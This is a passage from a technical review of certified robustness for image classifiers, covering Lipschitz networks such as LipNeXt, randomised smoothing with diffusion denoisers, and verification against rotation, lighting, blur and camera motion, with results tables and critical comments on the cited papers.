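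This argument needs an image at least about twice as wide as the kernel, a condition missing from Hu and colleagues' theorem. Their own proof has a gap. Its last step uses only that the weights sum to 1 or −1 and that their squares sum to 1, and the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 satisfy both. On a circular row of three pixels, these weights preserve lengths. The certificates are unaffected, because a shift preserves lengths in any case.

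LipNeXt shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Without these shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### Two billion parameters on ImageNet

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius, so the two results in each LipNeXt row come from different networks.

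| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

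At radius 1, the only earlier result is for a network about 40 times smaller, so the eight-point improvement is weak evidence for the architecture itself. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses synthetic images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet uses them. LipNeXt's efficiency is more impressive. On eight H100 graphics processors, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per epoch, while the much smaller BRONet took 10.5, partly because LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers.

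To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained smaller versions on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These are the results at radius 1. The parameter counts follow from the two square matrices in each layer.

| Layers | Channels | Parameters (approx.) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
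| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the parameters through extra width adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers beyond 64 barely improves it. Hu and colleagues also compared five shapes of network with a billion parameters each, and found certified accuracies from 28.6% for 8 layers to 30.0% for 32. They conclude that 32 layers is the best depth. But the 128-layer network in this comparison has a certified accuracy of 28.9%, while the same shape in the last row of the table has 26.8%. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger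 than the spread among the five shapes.

### Returns to more training data

On small datasets, enlarging the network alone can lower certified accuracy. Going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the network becomes robust around the training images but less so around new ones. To counter this, they add training images from a diffusion model, a generative network that produces images by removing noise step by step.

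| CIFAR-10 network | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

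The extra images add about 12 points at the largest radius for both architectures, far more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt does. Doubling the network's size afterwards adds less than one point at that radius. On ImageNet, which already has over a million photographs, synthetic images gave BRONet only 3.1 points. These results compare training with and without one set of extra images, so they don't show how the gain would change with ten times as many.

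An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 is almost large enough to cover all changes of up to two steps per pixel value, which requires 111/255. The best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, with one forward pass per image. The standard network that Kaulen trained for changes of up to two steps reached 66.04%, with up to 1,000 seconds of α,β-CROWN per image. Part of the difference is due to LipNeXt's harder specification, since the ℓ2 ball contains many changes that the ℓ∞ ball does not.

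### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Randomised smoothing puts no limit on the size of the network, but it needs a classifier that still works on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods that add a denoiser. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser becomes part of the base classifier. Two years later, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so neither network needed new training.

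A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in images at many noise levels. The program selects the level that matches the smoothing noise's standard deviation σ, estimates the noise once and subtracts it. The model's usual sequence of many small steps would be slower and could accumulate errors. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) confirms that additional random steps lower clean accuracy.

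The denoised image equals

original + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise),

with the noise measured in units of its standard deviation. The classifier therefore sees the original plus an error that grows with σ, and pretrained classifiers have never seen errors of this kind. Carlini and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the classifier, meaning some further training, on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and look for errors that mislead it. They draw random noise, adjust it by one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss, denoise the image and train on the result. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet.

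| Classifier behind the denoiser | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on misleading noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

The last row has the best published figures I would put beside LipNeXt's.

Each figure is based on only 100 test images, so the 64% at radius 1 could easily be off by nine points in either direction. That is still far above the 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at this radius, and at that rate size alone will not close the gap. The comparison favours smoothing in one respect, because its classifier and denoiser are pretrained, while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet alone.

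Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of reporting too large a radius, which caps the certified radius at 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. A larger σ raises this cap but lowers clean accuracy, in their case from 79% at σ = 0.5 to 68% at σ = 1.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. A second smoothed classifier makes the choice, and its certificate guarantees that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error add up. On ImageNet, this method certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. At the same radii, a pretrained classifier reaches 52.4% and 0% with a fixed σ of 0.5, and 37.4% and 24.0% with σ = 1. The adaptive method covers the whole range of radii with one system, but the better fixed σ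 certifies more images at each of these two radii.

Sampling remains slow. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds with their own method. Their ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters, 11 times as many as the one for CIFAR-10. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating how noise spreads through a local linear approximation of the network. A guarantee obtained this way also needs a bound on the approximation's error.

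Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy samples. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because when all of an image's noisy samples get the same label, doubling their number cuts the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius.

Converting the guarantee to ℓ∞ weakens it much more. An ℓ2 radius of r covers changes of only r/√d to each of an image's d values, so for a fixed r the guarantee shrinks as images gain pixels. On ImageNet, covering changes of two steps per value requires a radius of 3.04, at which the best classifier in the table certifies at most 29% of images. Covering eight steps requires a radius of 12.2, which with 10,000 samples requires a σ of at least 3.8, almost four times the full range of brightness.

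A better analysis of the same votes cannot avoid this loss. The worst classifier consistent with a given vote share has a flat boundary, which may be perpendicular to the direction in which all values change equally. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies in this direction, at a distance of ε√d. The argument assumes Gaussian noise and a certificate based only on the vote share, so it does not rule out methods that use more information about the classifier.

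### Verifying VGG-16 directly

Stanley Bak's VNN-COMP benchmark tests verifiers on VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, without smoothing or a special architecture. The benchmark's 18 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 within a total time budget of six hours. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and George Mason University's NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

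These results show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but they do not give a certified accuracy for VGG-16. Eighteen instances are too few, and the benchmark's description gives how many pixels may change but not by how much. The changes to whole images are probably very small, given that α,β-CROWN failed at 2/255 even on the much smaller adversarially trained network in the previous section.

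The convex relaxation barrier limits certification for larger changes. A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with a convex region that contains it. If the input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest such region is a triangle. The linear upper bound for the two-neuron network could not go below 3 because adjusting the slopes cannot make the triangles smaller.

At an input of zero, the triangle reaches a height of u·|l|/(u − l), while the ReLU's true output is 0. Doubling the range of inputs doubles this error, which widens the ranges in the next layer. The barrier applies to methods that relax each neuron separately and do not split the problem. Cutting planes and branch and bound can overcome it, but they take exponential time in the worst case. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no triangle, so when the change to the image is very small, even a network with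 138 million parameters can have few neurons to split.

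## Rotation, lighting and blur

A passing cloud or a tilting camera, unlike pixel noise, changes all the pixels of an image together, in a way that a few numbers can describe.

### Brightness and contrast

A simple model of lighting replaces every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

x′ = (1 + c)x + b,

where c changes the contrast and b the brightness. Suppose c lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. A white pixel can then darken by 0.3, which is about 76 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ ball that contains all these images needs a radius of 76/255, more than nine times the 8/255 that already defeats most certificates on CIFAR-10. A better verifier would not help much, because a ball this large can contain images that deserve a different label, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with digits.

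Suppose a classifier only checks whether one pixel, with value 0.7, is brighter than another, with value 0.2. Inside the ball, the first pixel can fall to 0.4 while the second rises to 0.5, which reverses the answer. A real change of lighting cannot reverse it, because the brightness b cancels when one pixel is subtracted from the other, and the contrast can shrink the difference from 0.5 to no less than 0.4.

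The exact set is also easy to give to a verifier. For a fixed photograph, x is constant, so x′ is a linear function of c and b, and one extra layer that takes c and b as inputs can compute the whole image. Pixel values in a real image are clipped to the range 0 to 1. Two ReLUs per pixel do this exactly, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is larger.

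Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, measured how much this helps. Their system, Semantify-NN, also uses such layers for hue, saturation and lightness. The table gives the average change it could certify for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Hue runs from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, and the other two from 0 to 1.

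| Method | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball, same radius for all pixels | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Separate radius for each pixel | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Exact layer | 0.395 | 0.169 | 0.080 |
| Exact layer, range split into parts | 1.794 | 0.389 | 0.273 |
| Smallest harmful change found by search | 1.964 | 0.404 | 0.303 |

The exact layer with splitting certifies a lightness range almost 300 times as wide as the norm ball does, and the search shows that this covers at least nine tenths of the true range. These figures are somewhat optimistic as robustness certificates because Mohapatra and colleagues tested each image against one randomly chosen wrong class rather than all nine.

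Shifts by a whole number of pixels need no such method, because there are finitely many and a program can run the network on each one. Brightness and angles vary continuously, so testing a million angles would leave those in between unchecked.

### How a pixel changes as an image turns

To find the value of a pixel in a rotated image, a program turns the pixel's position back by the angle θ and looks up that point in the original. The point usually falls between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them:

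(1 − u)(1 − v)·p₁ + u(1 − v)·p₂ + (1 − u)v·p₃ + uv·p₄,

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel with value p₁. Take a pixel ten columns to the right of the centre. Turning its position back by 5° moves it 0.87 rows up or down, so the new value comes almost entirely from the neighbouring row. Both u and v depend on the sine and cosine of θ, and the formula multiplies them together. The point also crosses into a new group of four pixels from time to time, which puts a kink in the curve.

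Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose this curve between two straight lines. They illustrate their system, DeepG, with one pixel of an MNIST digit and angles from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles:

| Angle θ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
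| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then finds the line that stays on or below all five points and is as close to them as possible on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.9θ, which touches the first and last points. This line is not yet a valid bound, because at 45 degrees it gives 0.36, but the pixel's real value is 0.30.

To correct the lower line, DeepG needs a limit on how far the line rises above the curve at any angle, including angles it has not sampled. If this excess changes by at most L per radian, then on an interval of width w it cannot exceed its value at the midpoint by more than L·w/2. DeepG uses this to calculate a limit on the excess for each interval, splits the interval with the highest limit, and repeats until the highest limit is close to the largest excess it has found. In the example, the excess is at most 0.10, so lowering the line to 0.97 − 0.9θ gives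 a sound lower line. DeepG corrects an upper line in the same way, by limiting how far it falls below the curve and raising it by that amount.

Once each pixel is bounded by a pair of lines, an ordinary verifier can carry those bounds through the network. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST digits that the network classified correctly, while constant bounds on each pixel certified 7.1%. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images and constant bounds certified 28.4%. The CIFAR-10 network classified 71.2% of unaltered images correctly, so DeepG's certified accuracy was about 62.5%.

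### Smaller angle ranges or tighter lines

Lines fit a curve better over a short range, so all these methods divide the angles into intervals and certify each one. Division is also necessary because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, if one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of them. A blend of images of a digit at widely different angles may look like another digit, in which case no single pass can certify the whole range.

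Semantify-NN needs especially many intervals because it bounds the operations in a rotation one after another, so errors accumulate. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would take about 40,000 intervals. They reduced the computation by calculating neuron ranges for each interval and then sharing one set of linear bounds across many intervals. On the small CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average certified rotation from 0.008 degrees without splitting to 10.65 degrees.

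In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead improved the fit within each interval. They placed two lines below the curve and two above it, so the bounds can follow a curve with one sharp bend. Their headline result, that this resolves up to 32% more cases, comes from 50 MNIST images and a small convolutional network, with no splitting of the range. For shearing, which slants the image, the share of certified images rose from 18% to 50%.

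The advantage of a second line nearly disappears once the range is split. For a combination of rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, with the range divided into four parts, DeepG certified 54.2% of images and Batten and colleagues' method certified 66.0%. But their verifier already certified 65.0% with single lines, so the second line added only one percentage point.

Super-DeepG takes the opposite approach and reduces the computation needed for small intervals. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, observe that the best line under a set of points must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore tries a line through each point and calculates the best slope directly, without an optimisation solver. It also checks the excess on a fixed grid instead of splitting intervals one by one. A graphics processor can do both steps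 for all pixels at once.

Super-DeepG certified 86% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees using 6-degree intervals, against 91% for Batten and colleagues' method. With 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98%, every image the network classified correctly, in 0.4 seconds each. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65% for rotations of up to 10 degrees in 1.9 seconds per image. DeepG got the same result in 40 minutes, although it ran on an ordinary processor.

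Even smaller intervals can make up for crude bounds if the network is trained with those bounds. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2023) introduced FGV, a verifier that uses constant bounds on each pixel and is fast enough to run during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, FGV certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, using intervals of 0.0002 degrees. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found that FGV certified at most 23% of images on a network without this training, however small the intervals.

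Larger images are harder to certify against rotation because pixels far from the centre move further. Rotating by one degree moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.4 pixels and the corner of an ImageNet photograph by about 2.8. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG used intervals of 0.02 degrees and certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

Splitting also requires a lot of computation when several quantities vary. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) run a single curve through the whole parameter space, so a search along one dimension can cover it. But they acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and give a wrong answer. Their method, which they call validation, lacks the unconditional guarantee of a sound verifier.

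### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing can scale to ImageNet if the noise affects the parameter of the change instead of the pixels. To certify brightness, for example, a program adds a random amount of brightness to each copy of the image and takes a majority vote. The argument from the first section then applies to a single number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the vote is safe against brightness changes of up to 0.3·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the vote. A 91% share covers changes of up to 0.4. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so the guarantee does not shrink on large images as it does for ℓ∞ noise.

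This works only if a change followed by a random change of the same kind equals a single change of that kind with a different parameter. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) calls such changes resolvable. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squares of the standard deviations add, so a blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 pixels equals a single blur of 5 pixels. Brightness and contrast changes are also resolvable if pixel values are not clipped. This condition excludes overexposure, because later darkening cannot restore the lost detail.

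Rotation is not resolvable. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once, because the program interpolates twice. TSS therefore returns to pixel noise and combines it with a grid of angles:

1. It rotates the image to each angle on the grid and uses ordinary smoothing to find the ℓ2 radius within which the label is safe.
2. It calculates an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest grid angle.
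3. If this limit is below the smallest of the safe radii, and all the labels agree, the whole range is certified.

The second step uses a much finer grid, with a Lipschitz constant to cover the angles between grid points. This takes little compute because it rotates the image without running the network. One CIFAR-10 setting had 556 main angles and 200 finer points between each adjacent pair, and the calculation took less than two seconds per image.

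The table gives the certified accuracy of TSS, then the accuracy of an ordinary network under the strongest attack Li, Weber and colleagues tried, both in per cent.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0 / 42.6 | 70.0 / 18.4 |
| Contrast ±40% and brightness ±40% | 82.4 / 9.6 | 61.4 / 0.0 |
| Rotation ±10° | 70.6 / 65.4 | – |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 / 21.4 | 30.4 / 37.0 |
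| Scaling ±30% | 58.8 / 51.2 | 26.4 / 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 61.4 / 9.0 | 26.8 / 21.2 |
| The same, with ℓ2 noise up to 0.05 | 55.2 / 0.4 | 26.6 / 14.0 |

The certified accuracy is far above an ordinary network's accuracy under attack for lighting changes, but below it for rotation and scaling on ImageNet. The TSS network scored 36.4% under the scaling attack, 13 points lower than the ordinary network, so in this case the defence reduced accuracy more than the known attacks did. Certification took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

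*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to further combinations of resolvable changes. It bounds how fast the winning class's share of the vote can fall as the parameters move away from zero, and adds up this bound along a path to the full change. If the share cannot drop below one half along the path, the label is safe. For single changes on ImageNet, the method mostly matches TSS. For brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, it certified 46% of images, compared with 2% for TSS.

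The theorem is exact, but Korzh and colleagues estimate the two functions in it by sampling and interpolation. They don't bound the errors in these estimates, so their certificates are weaker than those of TSS.

### Blur as a weighted average

Camera shake smears each point of a scene along a line. A convolution kernel can reproduce this by averaging neighbouring pixels. For a horizontal smear over three pixels, the weights are ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, introduce a strength z that moves gradually from the sharp image to the blurred one. The weights become

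z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3,

with z between 0 and 1. A pixel of value 0.9 between neighbours of 0.3 and 0.6 falls to 0.75 at z = 0.5 and to 0.6 at z = 1. Every pixel is a linear function of z, so a single linear layer in front of the network describes the blur exactly, without the bounding lines that rotation needs. Since z is the only input, the verifier can also split its range. Brückner and Lomuscio verified networks on several standard benchmarks where their baseline could not certify anything.

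### Several changes at once

A moving camera in poor light produces blur and sensor noise together. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, combined the two in one layer. They also let the blur kernel's weights vary separately, so one problem could cover a range of directions and uneven smears. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on 300 problems with horizontal motion blur and a 30-second time limit, using networks for datasets from MNIST to TinyImageNet.

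| Changes allowed | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur with one strength z | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Separate weights, and noise of up to 0.04 on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Separate weights, and noise of up to 0.04 on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

In most cases where a proof was lost, the verifier found a counterexample rather than timing out, so the networks do fail on the larger sets. But some of these failures may have little to do with blur. The weights of a real blur sum to 1, which keeps the overall brightness the same, but Duong and colleagues do not require this. In their example of a five-pixel smear at any angle from 0 to 45 degrees, 11 weights each range from 0 to 0.2. Their sum can be anything from 0 to 2.2, so the set includes a completely black image and images more than twice as bright as the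 original.

Pixel noise also removes the main advantage of parameterised changes, because the verifier again has too many inputs to split.

Combinations are difficult for smoothing for a different reason. The network must recognise images after several random changes at once, and the winning class may no longer get half the votes. Korzh and colleagues certified only 6% of ImageNet images for contrast changes of up to 20%, brightness changes of up to 0.2 and shifts of up to 15 pixels. With four changes over narrower ranges, including blur, they certified 20%. TSS had certified 32.8% for wider ranges of the same four changes, so their method accounts for part of the loss.

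### The range a deployed camera meets

The certified ranges for rotation are realistic. A camera fixed to a car tilts by a few degrees on most roads, and an airliner usually banks by no more than about 30 degrees. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but so far their method handles only classifiers.

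For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, seven out of ten photographs have no certificate. The certificates also apply only to rotations of a stored image. When a camera tilts, new scenery enters the corners, and TSS avoids this by blackening everything outside a central circle. A camera that moves forwards or sideways changes its viewpoint in three dimensions, which rotating a flat image cannot reproduce.

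The certified lighting ranges are narrower than they appear. Image files store light on a compressed scale, so a contrast factor of 1.4 corresponds to about twice as much light. Heavy cloud can reduce sunlight to an eighth or less. Automatic exposure corrects much of this dimming before the network receives the image, but it can't correct a shadow across half the road. The formula (1 + c)x + b doesn't cover that shadow either, because it applies the same c and b to every pixel.

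Fog, snow and frost have no comparably short formula. Li, Weber and colleagues tested their smoothed networks on simulated versions of these and other image corruptions. The networks were more accurate than ordinary ones, but none of the certificates covers these conditions.

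## A camera moving through a three-dimensional scene

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the image further than distant ones. In the simplest camera model, a point at depth Z and sideways offset X appears f·X/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Moving the camera sideways by t shifts the point by f·t/Z. With f = 500 and a move of 10 cm, a post 2 m away shifts by 25 pixels, but a wall 10 m away shifts by only 5. The post therefore covers one strip of wall and uncovers another. The original photograph does not show the uncovered strip, so a certificate needs a model of the scene.

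Small changes of viewpoint can matter more than large changes of lighting. In simulated tests of robot control models, *M-WAM* (2026) reports that raising the camera by 5 cm cut the success rates of existing models by 39 to 57 percentage points. Reducing the image brightness to 30% cut them by 7 to 12 points. (The paper's own model, which uses depth measurements and the camera's new calibration, lost 6.6 points to the camera shift.)

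Hidden surfaces are not a problem in two cases. If a camera turns without changing position, nothing new appears from behind an object, although new scenery enters at the edges. If the scene is a single flat surface, such as a traffic sign, one part of it cannot hide another. In both cases, a formula called a homography gives each pixel's new position. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the piecewise linear bounds of Batten and colleagues to homographies. The new version ran up to 89% faster and exposed weaknesses to camera motion in a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible. For scenes with depth, the method requires assuming that no object blocks the view of another.

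### MetaRoom and moves of ten micrometres

MetaRoom is a dataset for certifying classifiers in a scene with depth. It contains 20 indoor objects, each on a table in a simulated room. Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022). They recorded each room as a point cloud, a list of coloured points about 2.5 mm apart. To produce an image, a program projects all the points and gives each pixel the colour of the point nearest the camera among those that land in it.

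As the camera moves, a pixel keeps the same colour until a different point becomes the nearest one, and then its colour jumps. These jumps are harder to bound than the continuous colour changes that occur when a flat picture rotates. At a jump from black to white, the lower bounding line must be at black or below and the upper one at white or above, however short the range of camera movement.

The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses convolutional networks with four or six layers and images of 32 by 56 pixels. Kaulen and colleagues give typical camera moves of 0.00001 m (ten micrometres) along the viewing direction and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. MetaRoom's test cameras are 2.8 m from the centre of the room. At that depth, the ten-micrometre move shifts a point at the side of the image by about a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

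The moves are this small partly because separate limits for each pixel ignore how the pixels change together. Suppose a thin black post stands in front of a white wall, and a moving camera sees it in one of five neighbouring pixels. Each pixel can be black (0) or white (1), so its limits are 0 and 1. In every real image exactly one of the five is black, but the limits also allow an image with no post and an image with a black bar five pixels wide. A verifier that has only these limits cannot prove that a network always detects the post, even if the network does.

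Only the camera's position along a line varies, so the effective input dimension is one. Setting separate limits on each colour value in a MetaRoom image turns this into a box with up to 5,376 dimensions. Splitting the range of camera positions into parts restores much of the information this loses. If the post stays in the same pixel throughout a part, the limits for that part are exact. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues), an earlier paper on camera-steered drones, uses regions of camera positions that all produce the same image, so one run of the network covers a whole region.

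### Voting over camera positions

Camera-motion smoothing renders the scene from many random positions around the camera and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions, without using pixel limits. Two moves along the same line add up to a single move, so the motion is resolvable and the usual safe radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) applies, where σ is now the standard deviation of the random moves. Hidden surfaces cause no difficulty because the program renders every view from the point cloud.

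Hu, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 views per image and 99% confidence. The table gives their results for a 50-layer network trained separately for each type of motion.

| Camera motion | Range | Accuracy without motion | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
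| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

The ranges for forward motion and yaw are about ten thousand times as wide as those in the competition. In each row, σ equals the range, so a certificate requires about 84% of the vote. The test set has only 120 images, and each row covers motion along or around a single axis.

A robot that relies on these certificates must collect or render 1,000 views for every decision. On a real robot arm with a camera in its hand, Hu, Liu and colleagues voted over only ten views and issued no certificates. They tested camera movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees and counted an image as correct only if the classifier was right at all ten sampled positions. Voting raised this score by 0.1 to 3.5 points, depending on the direction of movement.

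*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for extra views at run time. Its classifier adds random pixel noise to copies of one photograph and takes a vote over the results. To certify the classifier, the method renders the scene from a grid of camera positions so fine that, between two neighbouring positions, each pixel has only the values it takes at those two positions. As in TSS, the range of camera positions is certified if images at neighbouring positions differ by less than the vote over noisy copies can tolerate.

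For moves of up to 10 mm towards or away from the object, this took 3,500 rendered views instead of 10,000. Certified accuracy fell from 49.1% with camera-motion smoothing to 39.2%, even with a diffusion model to remove the noise. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the paper's abstract is 39.2% as a share of 49.1%. Camera-motion smoothing did much worse than in 2022, probably because both methods used the same networks, which were trained for pixel noise.

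The grid also helps explain why the competition's moves are so small. Spread over 20 mm, 3,500 views are about 6 micrometres apart, and for rotation the spacing is about 0.00015 degrees. The competition's moves are therefore only a little larger than the steps needed to keep track of every pixel. Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, used a dense grid of this kind to compute linear bounds for ordinary verifiers. This gives a deterministic guarantee for the original network, but they found that it took less computation than smoothing only for small moves.

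### Rendering a range of camera positions at once

Point clouds produce abrupt jumps because each pixel shows exactly one point. A Gaussian splat scene consists instead of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. A program can learn these from photographs. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, developed AbstractSplat, which takes a range of camera positions and angles and computes lower and upper limits on every pixel. Rendering a single image takes four steps:

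1. The program converts each blob to the camera's coordinates. A centre μ becomes R(μ − t), where t is the camera's position and R describes its orientation.
2. It projects the blob onto the image. The centre lands f·X/Z pixels from the middle, and the blob becomes a flat ellipse whose shape is given by a 2 × 2 matrix Σ.
3. It computes how opaque the blob is at a given pixel. For a blob of opacity o whose ellipse is centred at m, the opacity at pixel u is a = o·exp(−q/2), where q = (u − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − m).
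4. It sorts the blobs by depth and adds up their colours. Each colour counts in proportion to the blob's opacity at the pixel and to the light that passes through the blobs in front.

AbstractSplat uses CROWN, the bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, to replace each operation with linear bounds. If the camera moves without turning, the first step is already linear. If it also turns, R varies too, and the program has to bound products of uncertain numbers.

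The second step divides by the depth Z. The graph of 1/Z curves upwards, so a line joining two of its points lies above it between them, and a tangent lies below it. For depths from 4 to 5 m, this gives the upper line 0.25 − 0.05(Z − 4) and the lower line 0.25 − 0.0625(Z − 4). At 5 m, the upper line gives the exact value of 0.2 and the lower line gives 0.1875. The exponential in the third step also curves upwards, so the same method works.

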